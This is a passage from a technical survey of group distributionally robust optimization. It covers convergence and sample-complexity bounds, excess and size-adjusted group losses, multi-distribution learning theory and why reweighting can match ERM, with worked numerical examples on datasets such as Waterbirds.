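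Let θ̄ be the average of θ_1 to θ_T, and let θ* be a robust solution. Soma and colleagues give a short proof that low regret makes θ̄ nearly optimal:

1. Since the losses are convex, the worst-group loss of θ̄ is at most max over q of (1/T) Σ_t L(θ_t, q).
2. By the definition of R_q, this maximum equals (1/T) Σ_t L(θ_t, q_t) + R_q/T.
3. By the definition of R_θ, the average in step 2 is at most (1/T) Σ_t L(θ*, q_t) + R_θ/T.
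4. No weights can make the loss of θ* exceed its worst-group loss, so the average in step 3 is at most the optimum.

The worst-group loss of θ̄ therefore exceeds the optimum by at most (R_θ + R_q)/T. If both regrets grow like √T, this bound shrinks like 1/√T.

For the exponentiated-gradient update, R_q is at most η_q T/2 + (log m)/η_q if the algorithm receives every group's loss in each round and the losses lie between 0 and 1. Increasing η_q raises the first term because the weights change too much in response to each round's losses, but lowers the second because they move away from their starting values sooner. The best choice, η_q = √(2(log m)/T), gives a regret of at most √(2T log m). For four groups and 10,000 rounds, this adds less than 0.017 to the worst-group loss.

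The argument does not cover the last iterate. With group losses of θ and 1 − θ, the pair (θ, q) circles the saddle point instead of settling there, although the average of the iterates approaches the saddle point. People who train neural networks normally keep the parameters from one chosen step rather than averaging over the whole run, so this guarantee would not cover their model even if its loss were convex.

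### The sample bound for uniform sampling

Sagawa and colleagues prove a rate for their algorithm under four conditions: the loss is convex in θ, lies between 0 and B_ℓ, has gradients of length at most B_∇, and θ stays in a convex set within distance B_Θ of the origin. After T steps, the expected excess of θ̄ over the optimal worst-group loss is at most

2m √(10(B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m)/T).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for T gives

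T = 40 m² (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m)/ε².

Each step uses one example, so the number of samples grows like m² (log m)/ε² when the other quantities are fixed. With four groups, all three constants equal to one, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 153,000 samples. This many samples are sufficient, but the algorithm may need fewer.

The factor m² arises because each step samples only one group. The proof multiplies that group's loss by m and counts the other losses as zero. This estimate is correct on average but up to m times as large as a single loss, and the error bound is proportional to that size.

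### Removing a factor of m

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid the large estimates by drawing one example from each of the m groups in every round. The error bound then has no factor m in front of the square root. Each round uses m samples, so the total number of samples grows like m (log m)/ε². With the same constants as before, this total falls from 153,000 to 38,000. They also prove an error bound that holds with high probability, which at 95% confidence is nearly eight times the bound on the expected error.

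Their second algorithm reaches the same order with one example per round by drawing group g with probability q_g instead of 1/m. The drawn example's gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the weighted gradient, without any rescaling that could increase its norm. Estimating the losses for the weight update is harder, because the algorithm rarely samples groups with low weight. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who learns about a slot machine's payout only by playing it.

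Dividing an observation by q_g, the probability of drawing its group, would correct for rare visits, but the result is very large when q_g is small. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate 1 − ℓ by (1 − ℓ)/(q_g + γ) for the drawn group, with a small γ > 0, and by zero for the others. This estimate is slightly too low on average, so the estimated losses of rarely visited groups are somewhat too high, and the algorithm visits those groups more often.

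Soma and colleagues use a similar bandit method, called EXP3P, and obtain an expected error of order

√((G²D² + M² m log m)/T),

where G bounds the gradients, D is the diameter of the parameter set and M is the range of the loss. Only the part that comes from choosing the weights grows with m.

An earlier version of their proof treated the losses as fixed in advance, although in this game they depend on the algorithm's own past random draws. Zhang and colleagues pointed out this gap, and the revised version uses EXP3P because its regret bound allows for such dependence. A variant based on the Tsallis entropy removes the factor log m, but only for a weaker error measure. That measure evaluates θ̄ at the saddle point's weights instead of at the worst weights for θ̄, so it does not bound the worst-group loss.

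Carmon and Hausler also reached m (log m)/ε² in 2022 by clipping the large estimates from uniform sampling. Zhang and colleagues note that this result holds only in expectation.

Soma and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the Adult income data, with six groups defined by race and gender. Over two million iterations, the error of all the algorithms fell roughly as 1/√T, as the theory predicts, and both new algorithms converged faster than that of Sagawa and colleagues.

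### A lower bound

Soma and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve much on these rates in the worst case. For fixed loss bounds, some convex problems require on the order of m/ε² samples, so the only open question is whether the factor log m is necessary.

A simplified version of the construction shows why. Each group's loss includes a coin flip that adds 0 or 1. The first m − 1 groups also add δ(1 − θ), and the last adds δθ, with θ between 0 and 1. If all the coins are fair, θ = 1/2 is best. If one of the first m − 1 coins lands on 1 with probability 1/2 + δ, then θ = 1 is best. Any θ the algorithm returns has an expected worst-group loss at least δ/4 above the optimum in one of these two cases.

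The algorithm therefore has to find out whether any coin is biased. Detecting a bias of δ takes about 1/δ² flips per coin, and any of the m − 1 coins could be the biased one, so the total is about m/δ² flips.

### Different numbers of samples per round

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) considers settings in which the number of available samples changes from round to round, for instance because reviewers can label only a limited number a day. An algorithm that needs a sample from each of the m groups would have to wait until it had them all, and one that uses a single sample per update would have to make many separate updates.

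Their algorithm draws one group according to q and chooses the other r − 1 groups uniformly from the rest, where r is the round's sample size. For r ≥ 2, group g's chance of appearing is

q_g + (1 − q_g)(r − 1)/(m − 1),

and the algorithm divides its observation by this probability. With four groups and r = 2, a group with a weight of 0.1 appears in 40% of rounds, so the division multiplies its observation by 2.5 instead of 10. For r = 1, the algorithm uses the slightly biased estimate described above.

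After t rounds with sample sizes r_1 to r_t, the error is of order

(1/t) √(m (log m) Σ_j 1/r_j),

with high probability and under the same kinds of assumptions: convex losses between 0 and 1, bounded gradients and a bounded parameter set. If r is constant, this becomes √(m (log m)/(rt)). The total number of samples, rt, therefore again grows like m (log m)/ε² for every r from 1 to m. Larger rounds reduce the number of updates but not the order of the number of samples. The algorithm does not need to know in advance how long it will run.

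Bai and colleagues tested their algorithm on linear classifiers, one of which used features from a frozen language model to classify online comments in 16 groups, with a random number of samples in each round. To reduce the largest group loss to 0.64, their algorithm needed 102,000 samples and 7 seconds, while a one-sample method needed 120,000 samples and 79 seconds. At the easier target of 0.68, their algorithm was still eight times faster than the one-sample method but used more samples, 69,000 against 61,000.

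### When the groups have limited data

These results assume that the algorithm can sample from any group without limit. With a fixed dataset it can reuse examples, but the bounds then apply to the worst-group loss on the training data. They apply directly to the worst-group loss on the underlying distributions only if every draw is a new example. On Waterbirds, a method that needs one new example per group in each round would have to stop after 56 rounds, because the smallest group has only 56 training examples.

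Zhang and colleagues propose sampling group g in each round with probability n_g/n_1, where n_1 is the size of the largest group. Without a correction for these unequal probabilities, the algorithm in effect multiplies each group's loss by n_g/n_1. Their bound is then better than the bound for stopping when the smallest group runs out of examples, but only for groups with at least √(n_1 n_m) examples, where n_m is the size of the smallest group. For Waterbirds this threshold is 443, so only the two largest groups benefit.

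The change also weakens the protection group DRO is meant to give. The loss on waterbirds over land is divided by 62, so it must be 62 times as high as the loss on landbirds over land to count equally. Zhang and colleagues note that their target is small when one model can do well on every group. When the groups conflict, the scaled objective protects the smallest group much less.

### Faster methods for fixed datasets

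On a fixed dataset of N examples, it is sometimes practical to compute the losses exactly. If the losses are smooth and convex, accelerated gradient descent on the log-sum-exp surrogate needs a number of steps that grows like 1/ε, as described earlier. Each step computes N gradients, so the total number of gradient computations grows like N/ε.

The second method in Carmon and Hausler's *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (2022) repeatedly minimises the objective within a small ball around a chosen point. The losses change little inside the ball, so weights computed at its centre remain nearly correct and the algorithm can sample from them. The number of gradients grows like N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and the losses do not have to be smooth.

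The table applies these formulas to Waterbirds, with m = 4 and N = 4,795. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the growth from one column to the next is informative.

| Method | Growth | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, bound of Sagawa and colleagues | m²/ε² | 160,000 | 16 million |
| Sampling methods of Soma, Zhang, Bai and their colleagues | m/ε² | 40,000 | 4 million |
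| Accelerated descent on log-sum-exp | N/ε | 480,000 | 4.8 million |
| Ball method of Carmon and Hausler | N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² | 113,000 | 1.5 million |

Sampling takes little computation at low accuracy, but full passes over the data become worthwhile as the required accuracy increases. The lower bound of order m/ε² applies to unknown distributions, so it does not contradict the ball method, which has access to the whole dataset.

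Variance reduction combines the two approaches. The algorithm periodically computes an accurate gradient at a reference point, and in between uses small batches only to estimate how the gradient has changed since then. Near the reference point the change is small, and so is the noise in its estimate. Yu and colleagues apply this to group DRO in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024). For smooth convex losses, the computation their method needs grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², though it also grows with the size of the dataset.

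### Non-convex models

The proofs above all use convexity, which neural networks lack. Without it, one step that fails is averaging the parameters. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, but averaging their parameters generally gives a network that computes a different function.

For non-convex losses, the usual goal is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero or nearly zero. Kinks complicate the definition. In the two-group example, the worst-group loss has a slope of −0.82 at θ = 0.59, although the minimum is only 0.01 away. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, therefore also use the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of a function Φ:

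Φ_λ(θ) = min over w of Φ(w) + ‖w − θ‖²/(2λ).

If the envelope's gradient at θ is small, θ lies close to a point where Φ has a small subgradient. At θ = 0.59 with λ = 0.1, the minimising w is 0.6 and the envelope's slope is only −0.1.

Konti and colleagues study a harder version of group DRO, in which the distribution within each group may also shift. In each iteration, their algorithm searches for a change to every training example that raises its loss, computes the group losses on the changed examples, and then updates q and θ much as Sagawa and colleagues do. Because each iteration uses the whole dataset, the analysis does not have to account for minibatch noise. One of its bounds assumes that every group's weight stays above a fixed positive number. This assumption can fail in long runs, because the exponentiated-gradient update drives a group's weight towards zero if its loss stays below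 the worst group's loss.

Khan and Xu's (2026) *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* allows small batches. It requires the objective to become convex in θ when a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² is added, which is true of any loss with bounded curvature. The method combines variance reduction with a penalty that keeps θ near a slowly moving copy of itself, and returns a randomly chosen iterate.

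Khan and Xu's rates depend on how quickly the second player's gradient shrinks near its best response. Group DRO is linear in q, so it falls at the slow end of the range they cover. For smooth losses, the number of gradients then grows like √N/ε⁴ on a fixed dataset and 1/ε⁶ with fresh samples. For certain losses with kinks, a class in which they include group DRO, the rates are √N/ε⁵ and 1/ε⁷. They point out that a method from 2018 already achieves about 1/ε⁶ for losses with kinks if the objective is concave in q. Group DRO meets that condition, so their more general result does not improve its rate with fresh samples.

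In these results ε measures the size of a gradient, not the distance from the lowest worst-group loss, so the rates are not comparable with the convex ones. A useless model can also have a small gradient. For example, a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and all parameters set to zero gives both Waterbirds labels a probability of 1/2 for every photograph. All four group losses are then log 2, about 0.69, so every choice of q is a best response. With equal weights on the groups, the gradient with respect to every parameter is exactly zero, so the network meets the stationarity condition exactly.

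Random initial parameters make that point easy to avoid, but the theorems do not rule out other poor stationary points. They also do not cover the algorithm as people usually run it on neural networks, with momentum, a constant η_q and parameters taken from a single step. Experiments are needed to determine whether it reaches a low worst-group training loss in that setting.

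## Raw, excess and size-adjusted losses

Group DRO directs training towards the group with the highest loss, but that group may be hard for any model or have the noisiest labels. If 30% of a group's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, no classifier can have an expected cross-entropy below 0.61. With 5% wrong labels, the limit is 0.20. The noisier group can therefore keep nearly all the weight after its loss has almost stopped falling, while the other groups get little training.

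Something similar happened when Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, trained speech-recognition models on sets of six languages. Their loss tends to be higher for longer recordings. Many of the Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight, although it was among the languages the models transcribed best. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the error rate of the worst language in 7 of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14. In the worst case, the highest error rate for any language rose from 66.9% to 105.4%. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors.)

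### Excess loss and minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing each group with its own best attainable loss. Let L*_g be the lowest value of L_g(θ) over all θ. The excess loss of group g is L_g(θ) − L*_g, and the new objective is

min over θ of max over g of [L_g(θ) − L*_g].

Agarwal and Zhang call the excess loss "regret" and the objective minimax regret. In the convergence proofs, "regret" instead meant a player's shortfall over many rounds. The reference levels L*_g are constants, so each group's excess loss has the same gradient as its raw loss and is convex whenever the raw loss is.

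In the two-group example, the reference levels are 0 and 0.2. Subtracting them leaves excess losses of θ² and (θ − 1)², and the solution moves from θ = 0.6 to θ = 0.5, where both excess losses are 0.25. The raw losses there are 0.25 and 0.45. Compared with the raw solution, group 1's raw loss is 0.11 lower and group 2's is 0.09 higher.

Agarwal and Zhang give an example with a larger difference. A model has to predict a number under squared loss, and it can only predict 0.3 or 0.6. The first source always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability.

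| Prediction | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 | Excess on source 1 | Excess on source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

The worst raw loss is lower at 0.6 than at 0.3 (0.26 instead of 0.29), so minimising it selects 0.6. Moving from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the loss on the noisy source by 0.03 but raises it on the other by 0.21. Minimax regret selects 0.3, which is equally far from the two sources' means of 0.1 and 0.5.

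### Estimating the reference levels

L*_g is unknown in advance, and finding it requires training a model for group g alone. The algorithm of Agarwal and Zhang also solves a complete weighted training problem in every round. Their analysis suggests n² rounds for n examples, which would be 23 million training runs for Waterbirds.

In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) made this much faster by training the shared model and one extra model per group at the same time. In each round, their algorithm draws an example from every group and updates the group weights using the difference between the shared model's loss and the group model's loss on that example. For convex losses, the number of samples it needs grows at nearly the same rate as for the best raw-loss methods. On the Adult income data, it reduced the largest excess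 loss to 0.03 in 20 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the earlier method. With four groups, it still has to train five models instead of one.

Errors in the reference levels shift the solution unless they are the same for every group. In the two-group example, if the reference level for group 1 is correct and the one for group 2 is b, the solution is θ = (1.2 − b)/2. If an undertrained reference model gives b = 0.4 instead of 0.2, θ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and group 2's true excess loss rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Zhang and colleagues prove that such errors raise the largest excess loss by at most twice the largest error, which is 0.4 here, compared with an actual rise of 0.11.

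Reference levels are hardest to estimate for small groups. A large network trained on the 56 waterbirds over land would fit them almost perfectly, so its training loss would not show how hard the group is. Its loss on new photographs would mostly reflect the shortage of data, and using that loss as the reference level would take weight away from the group that needs it. Zhang and colleagues excluded a version of the Adult data with unequal group sizes from one experiment because it had too few samples to estimate the reference levels accurately.

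*Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) extends its variance-reduced method to excess losses, using each group's lowest training loss as the reference level. This choice does not help for large networks. If a network can fit every group perfectly, these minimums are all about zero, so the excess training loss is about the same as the raw training loss.

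Using one reference model for all groups and subtracting its loss on each takes less computation. But if the reference model minimises some weighted average of the group losses, no model of the same kind can improve on it in every group, because that would lower the average. The reference model is then a solution of the new problem. In the two-group example, using the ERM model as the reference returns θ = 0.1. A shared reference can still be useful if its training is incomplete or if the goal is to find the group weights. Ban, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *HAR-DoReMi* that DoReMi, a method for choosing the mix of text in a language model's training data, keeps the weights.

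Bartelds and colleagues agree that excess loss would be ideal, but they know of no reliable way to estimate the reference levels for speech, and dividing the loss by the length of the recording did not solve the problem. They instead match the total length of audio in each batch and multiply each language's weight by

exp(η_q L_g/(q_g + α)),

so that a language with a large weight gains less from a high loss. If the losses stay fixed and all weights remain positive, q_g + α ends up proportional to L_g. Suppose one of six languages has twice the loss of the other five. With α = 0.1, its weight settles at 0.36, whereas under ordinary group DRO it would approach 1. With both changes, the worst language had a lower error rate than under ordinary training or group DRO in all 14 settings.

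### Offsets in the softmax weights

Any reference level b_g enters the log-sum-exp surrogate as an offset:

(1/η) log Σ_g exp(η(L_g(θ) − b_g)).

The gradient is still Σ_g q_g ∇L_g, but the weights are now proportional to

exp(η(L_g − b_g)) = exp(−η b_g) × exp(η L_g).

The offset is therefore equivalent to giving group g a prior weight of exp(−η b_g), where the version with data shares uses p_g. An offset of 0.2 multiplies a group's relative weight by 0.14 when η = 10 and by 2 × 10⁻⁹ when η = 100.

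As η grows, the effect of a fixed prior weight thus disappears, as it does with data shares, but the effect of a fixed offset remains. In the two-group example, a fixed offset of 0.2 on group 2 keeps the solution at 0.5 for every η.

The exponentiated-gradient algorithm subtracts the offset at every step, so errors in the offset accumulate as the losses do. If η_q is 0.01, the algorithm observes every group at each step, and one group's reference level is 0.1 too low, that group's relative weight grows by a factor of 2.7 every 1,000 steps until the losses have changed enough to compensate.

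### Adjusting for group size

Sagawa and colleagues use an offset with the opposite sign to give small groups more weight. Their concern is that training loss understates test loss, and does so most for small groups. In a Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. They therefore minimise

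max over g of [L_g(θ) + C/√n_g],

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant chosen by trial. The added term is a rough estimate of the difference between test and training loss. It follows the general form of statistical bounds on that difference, which typically shrink like 1/√n. In ERM, such a term would be a constant added to the average and would have no effect.

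On Waterbirds, C = 2 gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. It adds 0.27 to the loss on waterbirds over land and 0.03 to the loss on landbirds over land. If the two groups had equal training losses, a softmax with η = 10 would give the rare group about ten times the weight of the common one.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, unadjusted | Worst-group accuracy, adjusted | Average accuracy, unadjusted | Average accuracy, adjusted |
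|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.6% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 86.7% | 87.8% | 93.5% | 93.4% |

The adjustment removed more than a third of the worst group's errors on Waterbirds but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. The worst-group gain is about three standard errors, which account for the limited size of the test set but not for variation between training runs. On CelebA, the gain of 1.1 points corresponds to about two of the 180 blond men in the test set, so it could easily be chance. A smaller effect is also expected there because the smallest group has 1,387 examples, so for the same C the difference between the largest and smallest adjustments is only a fifth of that on Waterbirds.

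Sagawa and colleagues tried integer values of C from 0 to 5. With C = 4 on Waterbirds, the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones. Choosing C well requires a validation set with enough examples of the rare groups, so the balanced Waterbirds validation set helps with this too.

Zhang and colleagues take the opposite approach to unequal group sizes, multiplying the excess losses of larger groups by larger factors. With the group sizes in Waterbirds, their formula would weight the excess loss on landbirds over land 4.4 times as heavily as that on waterbirds over land. Like the scaled raw losses described earlier, these factors are meant to make use of the larger groups' extra data. In an experiment with artificial data, the factors improved the results on every group except the smallest, where they made little difference.

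Size adjustments and excess losses can be combined. A group's excess loss on new data is its training loss, plus the difference between its test and training loss, minus its best attainable loss. A small group with noisy labels would then gain weight because it is small and lose weight because its labels are noisy. However, both corrections are hardest to estimate for small groups.

### What should be equalised

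The case for raw loss is that people bear the whole loss, not just the excess. Suppose a diagnostic model misses 20% of cases at one hospital and 5% at another. Even if the best possible model would still miss 18% at the first hospital, its patients bear the full 20% miss rate. If further training could reduce that rate to 19%, they arguably have the stronger claim to the improvement, whatever the cause of their disadvantage.

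The best attainable loss also depends on the available data and the type of model. If a group's photographs come from bad cameras, subtracting a high reference level treats the effect of poor equipment as inherent to the group. Training on raw loss doesn't improve the photographs either, but reporting the raw loss makes the problem visible.

Excess loss can also lead to a poor choice when the best model differs greatly from group to group. Agarwal and Zhang show this with an example that has three possible models. The table uses 0.51 for a value they give only as slightly above 0.5.

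| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Excess on group 1 | Excess on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

Minimax regret selects B, which is better than C by 0.01 on group 1 and worse by 0.5 on group 2. Raw loss selects C, which Agarwal and Zhang describe as arguably the right choice. The selection of B is partly due to taking the maximum over groups, since averaging the two excess losses would also select C.

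Zhang and colleagues created six groups in which between 5% and 30% of the labels were wrong. Training on raw loss gave lower losses on the two noisiest groups, and training on excess loss gave lower losses on the other four. On the Adult dataset, raw loss did slightly better on the three groups with the highest losses. The hardest groups can therefore still gain when training focuses on them.

However, the moral argument for raw loss works only if the loss measures harm. The high loss on Spanish came from long recordings, not poor transcriptions, so it gave Spanish speakers no special claim. Wrong labels also raise a group's measured loss, even if the model's predictions are correct. The argument is strongest when the labels are accurate and the outcome is hard to predict, as it may be at the first hospital.

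Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) raise a different objection in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Group-robust preference optimisation trains a language model to minimise the largest preference loss of any group, but they point out that lowering this maximum does not control how far the other groups remain from their lowest attainable losses. The same is true of group DRO in general. In the earlier variant of the two-group example, the raw solution has losses of 1.0 and 1.5. Group 2 is at its lowest attainable loss, but group 1 is 1.0 above its own, which cannot be inferred from the bound of 1.5 on both losses.

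Minimax regret bounds every group's distance from its own optimum, but only by the largest such distance. If the groups need different parameters, that distance can be large because no single model can bring them all close to their optima. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this conflict by letting the system respond differently to different groups, which requires knowing a user's groups when the system is in use.

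They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the average rating it could get from its best fixed choice (possibly a random mix of coffees) by the average rating it actually got. For the worst group, this ratio was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with a method that learned one choice for everyone, and 1.12 when the coffee was picked at random. They did not include a method that minimises the largest group loss, so the objection to such methods rests on the argument, not this experiment.

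## Theory of worst-group loss on unseen data

A model's worst-group loss on new data depends on each group's training loss and on how much the group's loss on new examples exceeds it. Unless every step uses fresh examples, a better optimiser can lower only the training loss.

Let L_g^test(θ) be the expected loss on a new example from group g. The group's generalisation gap is

δ_g(θ) = L_g^test(θ) − L_g(θ),

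so the worst-group test loss is max_g [L_g(θ) + δ_g(θ)]. Suppose two groups have training losses of 0.30 and 0.20 and gaps of 0.02 and 0.25. Group DRO concentrates on the first group, but the second has the higher loss on new data, 0.45 against 0.32.

### Why the smallest group usually has the largest gap

For a model fixed in advance, the average loss on n_g examples differs from the expected loss by about s/√n_g, where s is the standard deviation of individual losses. With s = 0.5, this difference is 0.067 for the 56 waterbirds over land and 0.008 for the 3,498 landbirds over land. It is as likely to be positive as negative, so it creates no gap between the two losses on average.

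The gap arises because training chooses θ to fit the training examples, including their chance features. In linear regression, the gap can be calculated exactly. A model with p parameters, fitted to n examples whose labels have noise of variance 1, has an expected squared error of 1 − p/n on those labels and 1 + p/n on new labels for the same inputs. With ten parameters, the gap of 2p/n is 0.36 for 56 examples and 0.006 for 3,498. A model shared across groups is less able to fit one group's chance features, but a large network can still easily memorise 56 photographs. A small group can have a small gap if its examples are easy.

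Shifting weight to small groups also makes the training objective less reliable. If individual losses have the same variance s² in every group, the weighted loss of a fixed model has variance s² Σ_g q_g²/n_g. On Waterbirds, weights equal to the data shares make this loss as precise as an average over all 4,795 examples. Equal weights reduce that to about 650 examples, and putting all the weight on the smallest group reduces it to 56.

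### Learning from several distributions at once

The theory of multi-distribution learning concerns how many examples are needed to find a predictor whose worst expected loss over m distributions, one for each group, is within ε of the best in some class of models. The theory covers classification error, which is not convex, so its results are stated in terms of the class's VC dimension d instead of bounds on gradients. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight-line classifiers in a plane.

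Learning a single distribution requires about d/ε² examples, so learning m distributions separately requires about dm/ε². Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) asked in *Open Problem* whether roughly (d + m)/ε² examples would be enough. The methods known at the time needed either an additional dm/ε examples or a number that grew like d/ε⁴.

Within months, two independent papers showed that the answer is yes. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reached (d + m)/ε² up to logarithmic factors, matching the known lower bound. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) reached it up to a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of m/ε. With d = 1,000, m = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed falls from 10 million to 110,000. With the four groups of Waterbirds, the same formulas give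 at most a fourfold saving.

### Why adaptive sampling saves examples

Some groups are harder to learn than others, but nobody knows beforehand which ones, so a plan fixed in advance must collect as many examples from every group as the hardest might need. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) illustrates the waste with groups that share no useful information. Ignoring constants, one group needs d examples, √m groups need d/√m each, and the rest need d/m each.

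With d = 1,000 and m = 100, these requirements are 1,000, 100 and 10 examples. An adaptive learner can proceed in three rounds:

1. It draws 10 examples from each of the 100 groups, which is enough to learn and recognise the easy ones.
2. It draws 100 examples from each of the 11 remaining groups.
3. It draws 1,000 examples from the one group that is still unsolved.

The total is 3,100, compared with 100,000 for drawing 1,000 from every group. With only two rounds, the learner has to skip a step, and the total rises to the order of d√m, or 10,000.

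This example assumes that some model makes no errors at all. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues works without that assumption. In each round it finds the model with the lowest weighted loss, measures that model's loss on every group, and updates the weights with an exponentiated-gradient rule. To estimate the weighted loss accurately for all models and all weights, it needs about

n_g ≥ q_g (d + m)/ε²

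examples from each group. The variance formula above shows why: with these numbers, Σ_g q_g²/n_g is at most ε²/(d + m). Since the weights sum to one, a single set of weights requires only about (d + m)/ε² examples in total.

The weights change during training, however, and the algorithm keeps its old examples, so each group needs enough examples for the highest weight it ever reaches. If each group held all the weight at some point, these highest weights would sum to m and the saving would disappear. The hardest part of the proof is showing that this cannot happen. For large weights, the proof shows that a group's weight needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from 1/8 to 1/4. At most eight groups can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once, and the whole run lasts only about (log m)/ε² rounds, so few groups ever reach a large weight. A more elaborate version of the argument covers small weights.

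Peng reduces the number of rounds instead. That number grows with the square of the range of the group losses, so the algorithm uses a cruder version of itself to keep the range small. This lowers the total number of samples from the order of (d + m)/ε⁴ to (d + m)/ε³. Repeating this step lowers the exponent of 1/ε to 8/3 and then closer and closer to 2.

Adaptive collection can be slow, because each round has to wait for the previous one. Haghtalab and colleagues show that about √m rounds are enough for the total of (d + m)/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas earlier methods needed more rounds as ε shrank.

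The difficulty remains when the dataset has already been collected. Awasthi and colleagues point out that a lower bound of order dm/ε² is then unavoidable, because the learner cannot choose which group the next example comes from. Group DRO on Waterbirds can increase the weight of waterbirds over land, but it still has only 56 of them. The small totals apply when a team can collect more data from the groups that turn out to be hard. Even then, the VC dimension of a large network is so high that the formulas give little indication of how many photographs it needs.

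Noisy labels limit the gains further. For a single distribution, if the probability of a wrong label stays bounded below 1/2, the number of examples needed can grow like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that learning m distributions together still requires on the order of m/ε² examples, even if the learner may return a different classifier for each one. The extra examples are needed to certify that a classifier is nearly optimal, and only learning each distribution separately avoids this requirement. They also find that competing with each distribution's own lowest possible error multiplies the number of examples by a factor that depends on m. This result is unfavourable for excess losses, which use a similar reference level.

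### Why the result needs a combined predictor

The model found in any one round is fitted to that round's weights and may have a high error on a group whose weight was low. Suppose model A has an error of 0 on group 1 and 0.4 on group 2, and model B has the reverse. Either model alone has a worst-group error of 0.4. Choosing between them by a coin flip for each prediction gives an expected error of 0.2 on both groups.

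Zhang and colleagues therefore return a randomised predictor, which picks one of the models from the run at random. The earlier convergence proof averaged the parameters and relied on convex losses. Picking a model at random makes the expected loss equal the average of the models' losses, so the argument no longer needs convexity. But identical inputs can then receive different answers. Some other algorithms take a majority vote of their models, which is deterministic but may lie outside the original model class.

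An algorithm that must output a single model from the class can need nearly as many examples as learning each group separately. Zhang and colleagues construct problems in which any such algorithm needs on the order of dm/ε² examples, even if it samples adaptively. People who use group DRO normally deploy one network, so the better bound does not cover their procedure.

### When every training loss is zero

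A model that fits every training example perfectly minimises both the average and the worst-group training loss. The gradients show what happens as training approaches such a model.

With two labels, the cross-entropy loss on an example is ℓ = log(1 + exp(−z)), where the margin z is the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label. Its slope with respect to z has size 1 − exp(−ℓ), which never exceeds ℓ. If no example's margin has a gradient longer than B, then

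‖∇L_g‖ ≤ B L_g.

As long as B stays bounded, each group's gradient therefore vanishes with its loss.

The softmax weights become equal at the same time, because they depend only on the differences between the losses. The surrogate with data shares returns to the ERM weights instead. A size adjustment would keep the weights unequal, but they would multiply gradients that are almost zero.

The weights in the exponentiated-gradient algorithm depend on accumulated losses, so they can stay unequal. They converge if the difference between the accumulated losses converges.

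On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM and group DRO both reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on every group and 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds, both methods fitted the training images essentially perfectly, but worst-group test accuracy was 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for group DRO. Many models can have zero training loss, and the objective does not determine which one training will reach.

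### Why reweighting can lead to the same model as ERM

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies which model the training process reaches. Its results cover any method that trains on a weighted average of example losses, including group DRO, whose weights change during training.

The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input x_i, so every step moves θ along a combination of the inputs, whatever the weights. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels from a given starting point. Every weighting that drives the training loss to zero therefore leads to the same θ.

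For example, let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with labels 3 and 0. Starting from θ = 0, gradient descent can only reach linear combinations of these two vectors. The only combination that fits both labels is twice the first vector minus the second, (2, −1, 1). The parameters (3, 0, 0) also fit both labels, but gradient descent cannot reach them under any choice of weights.

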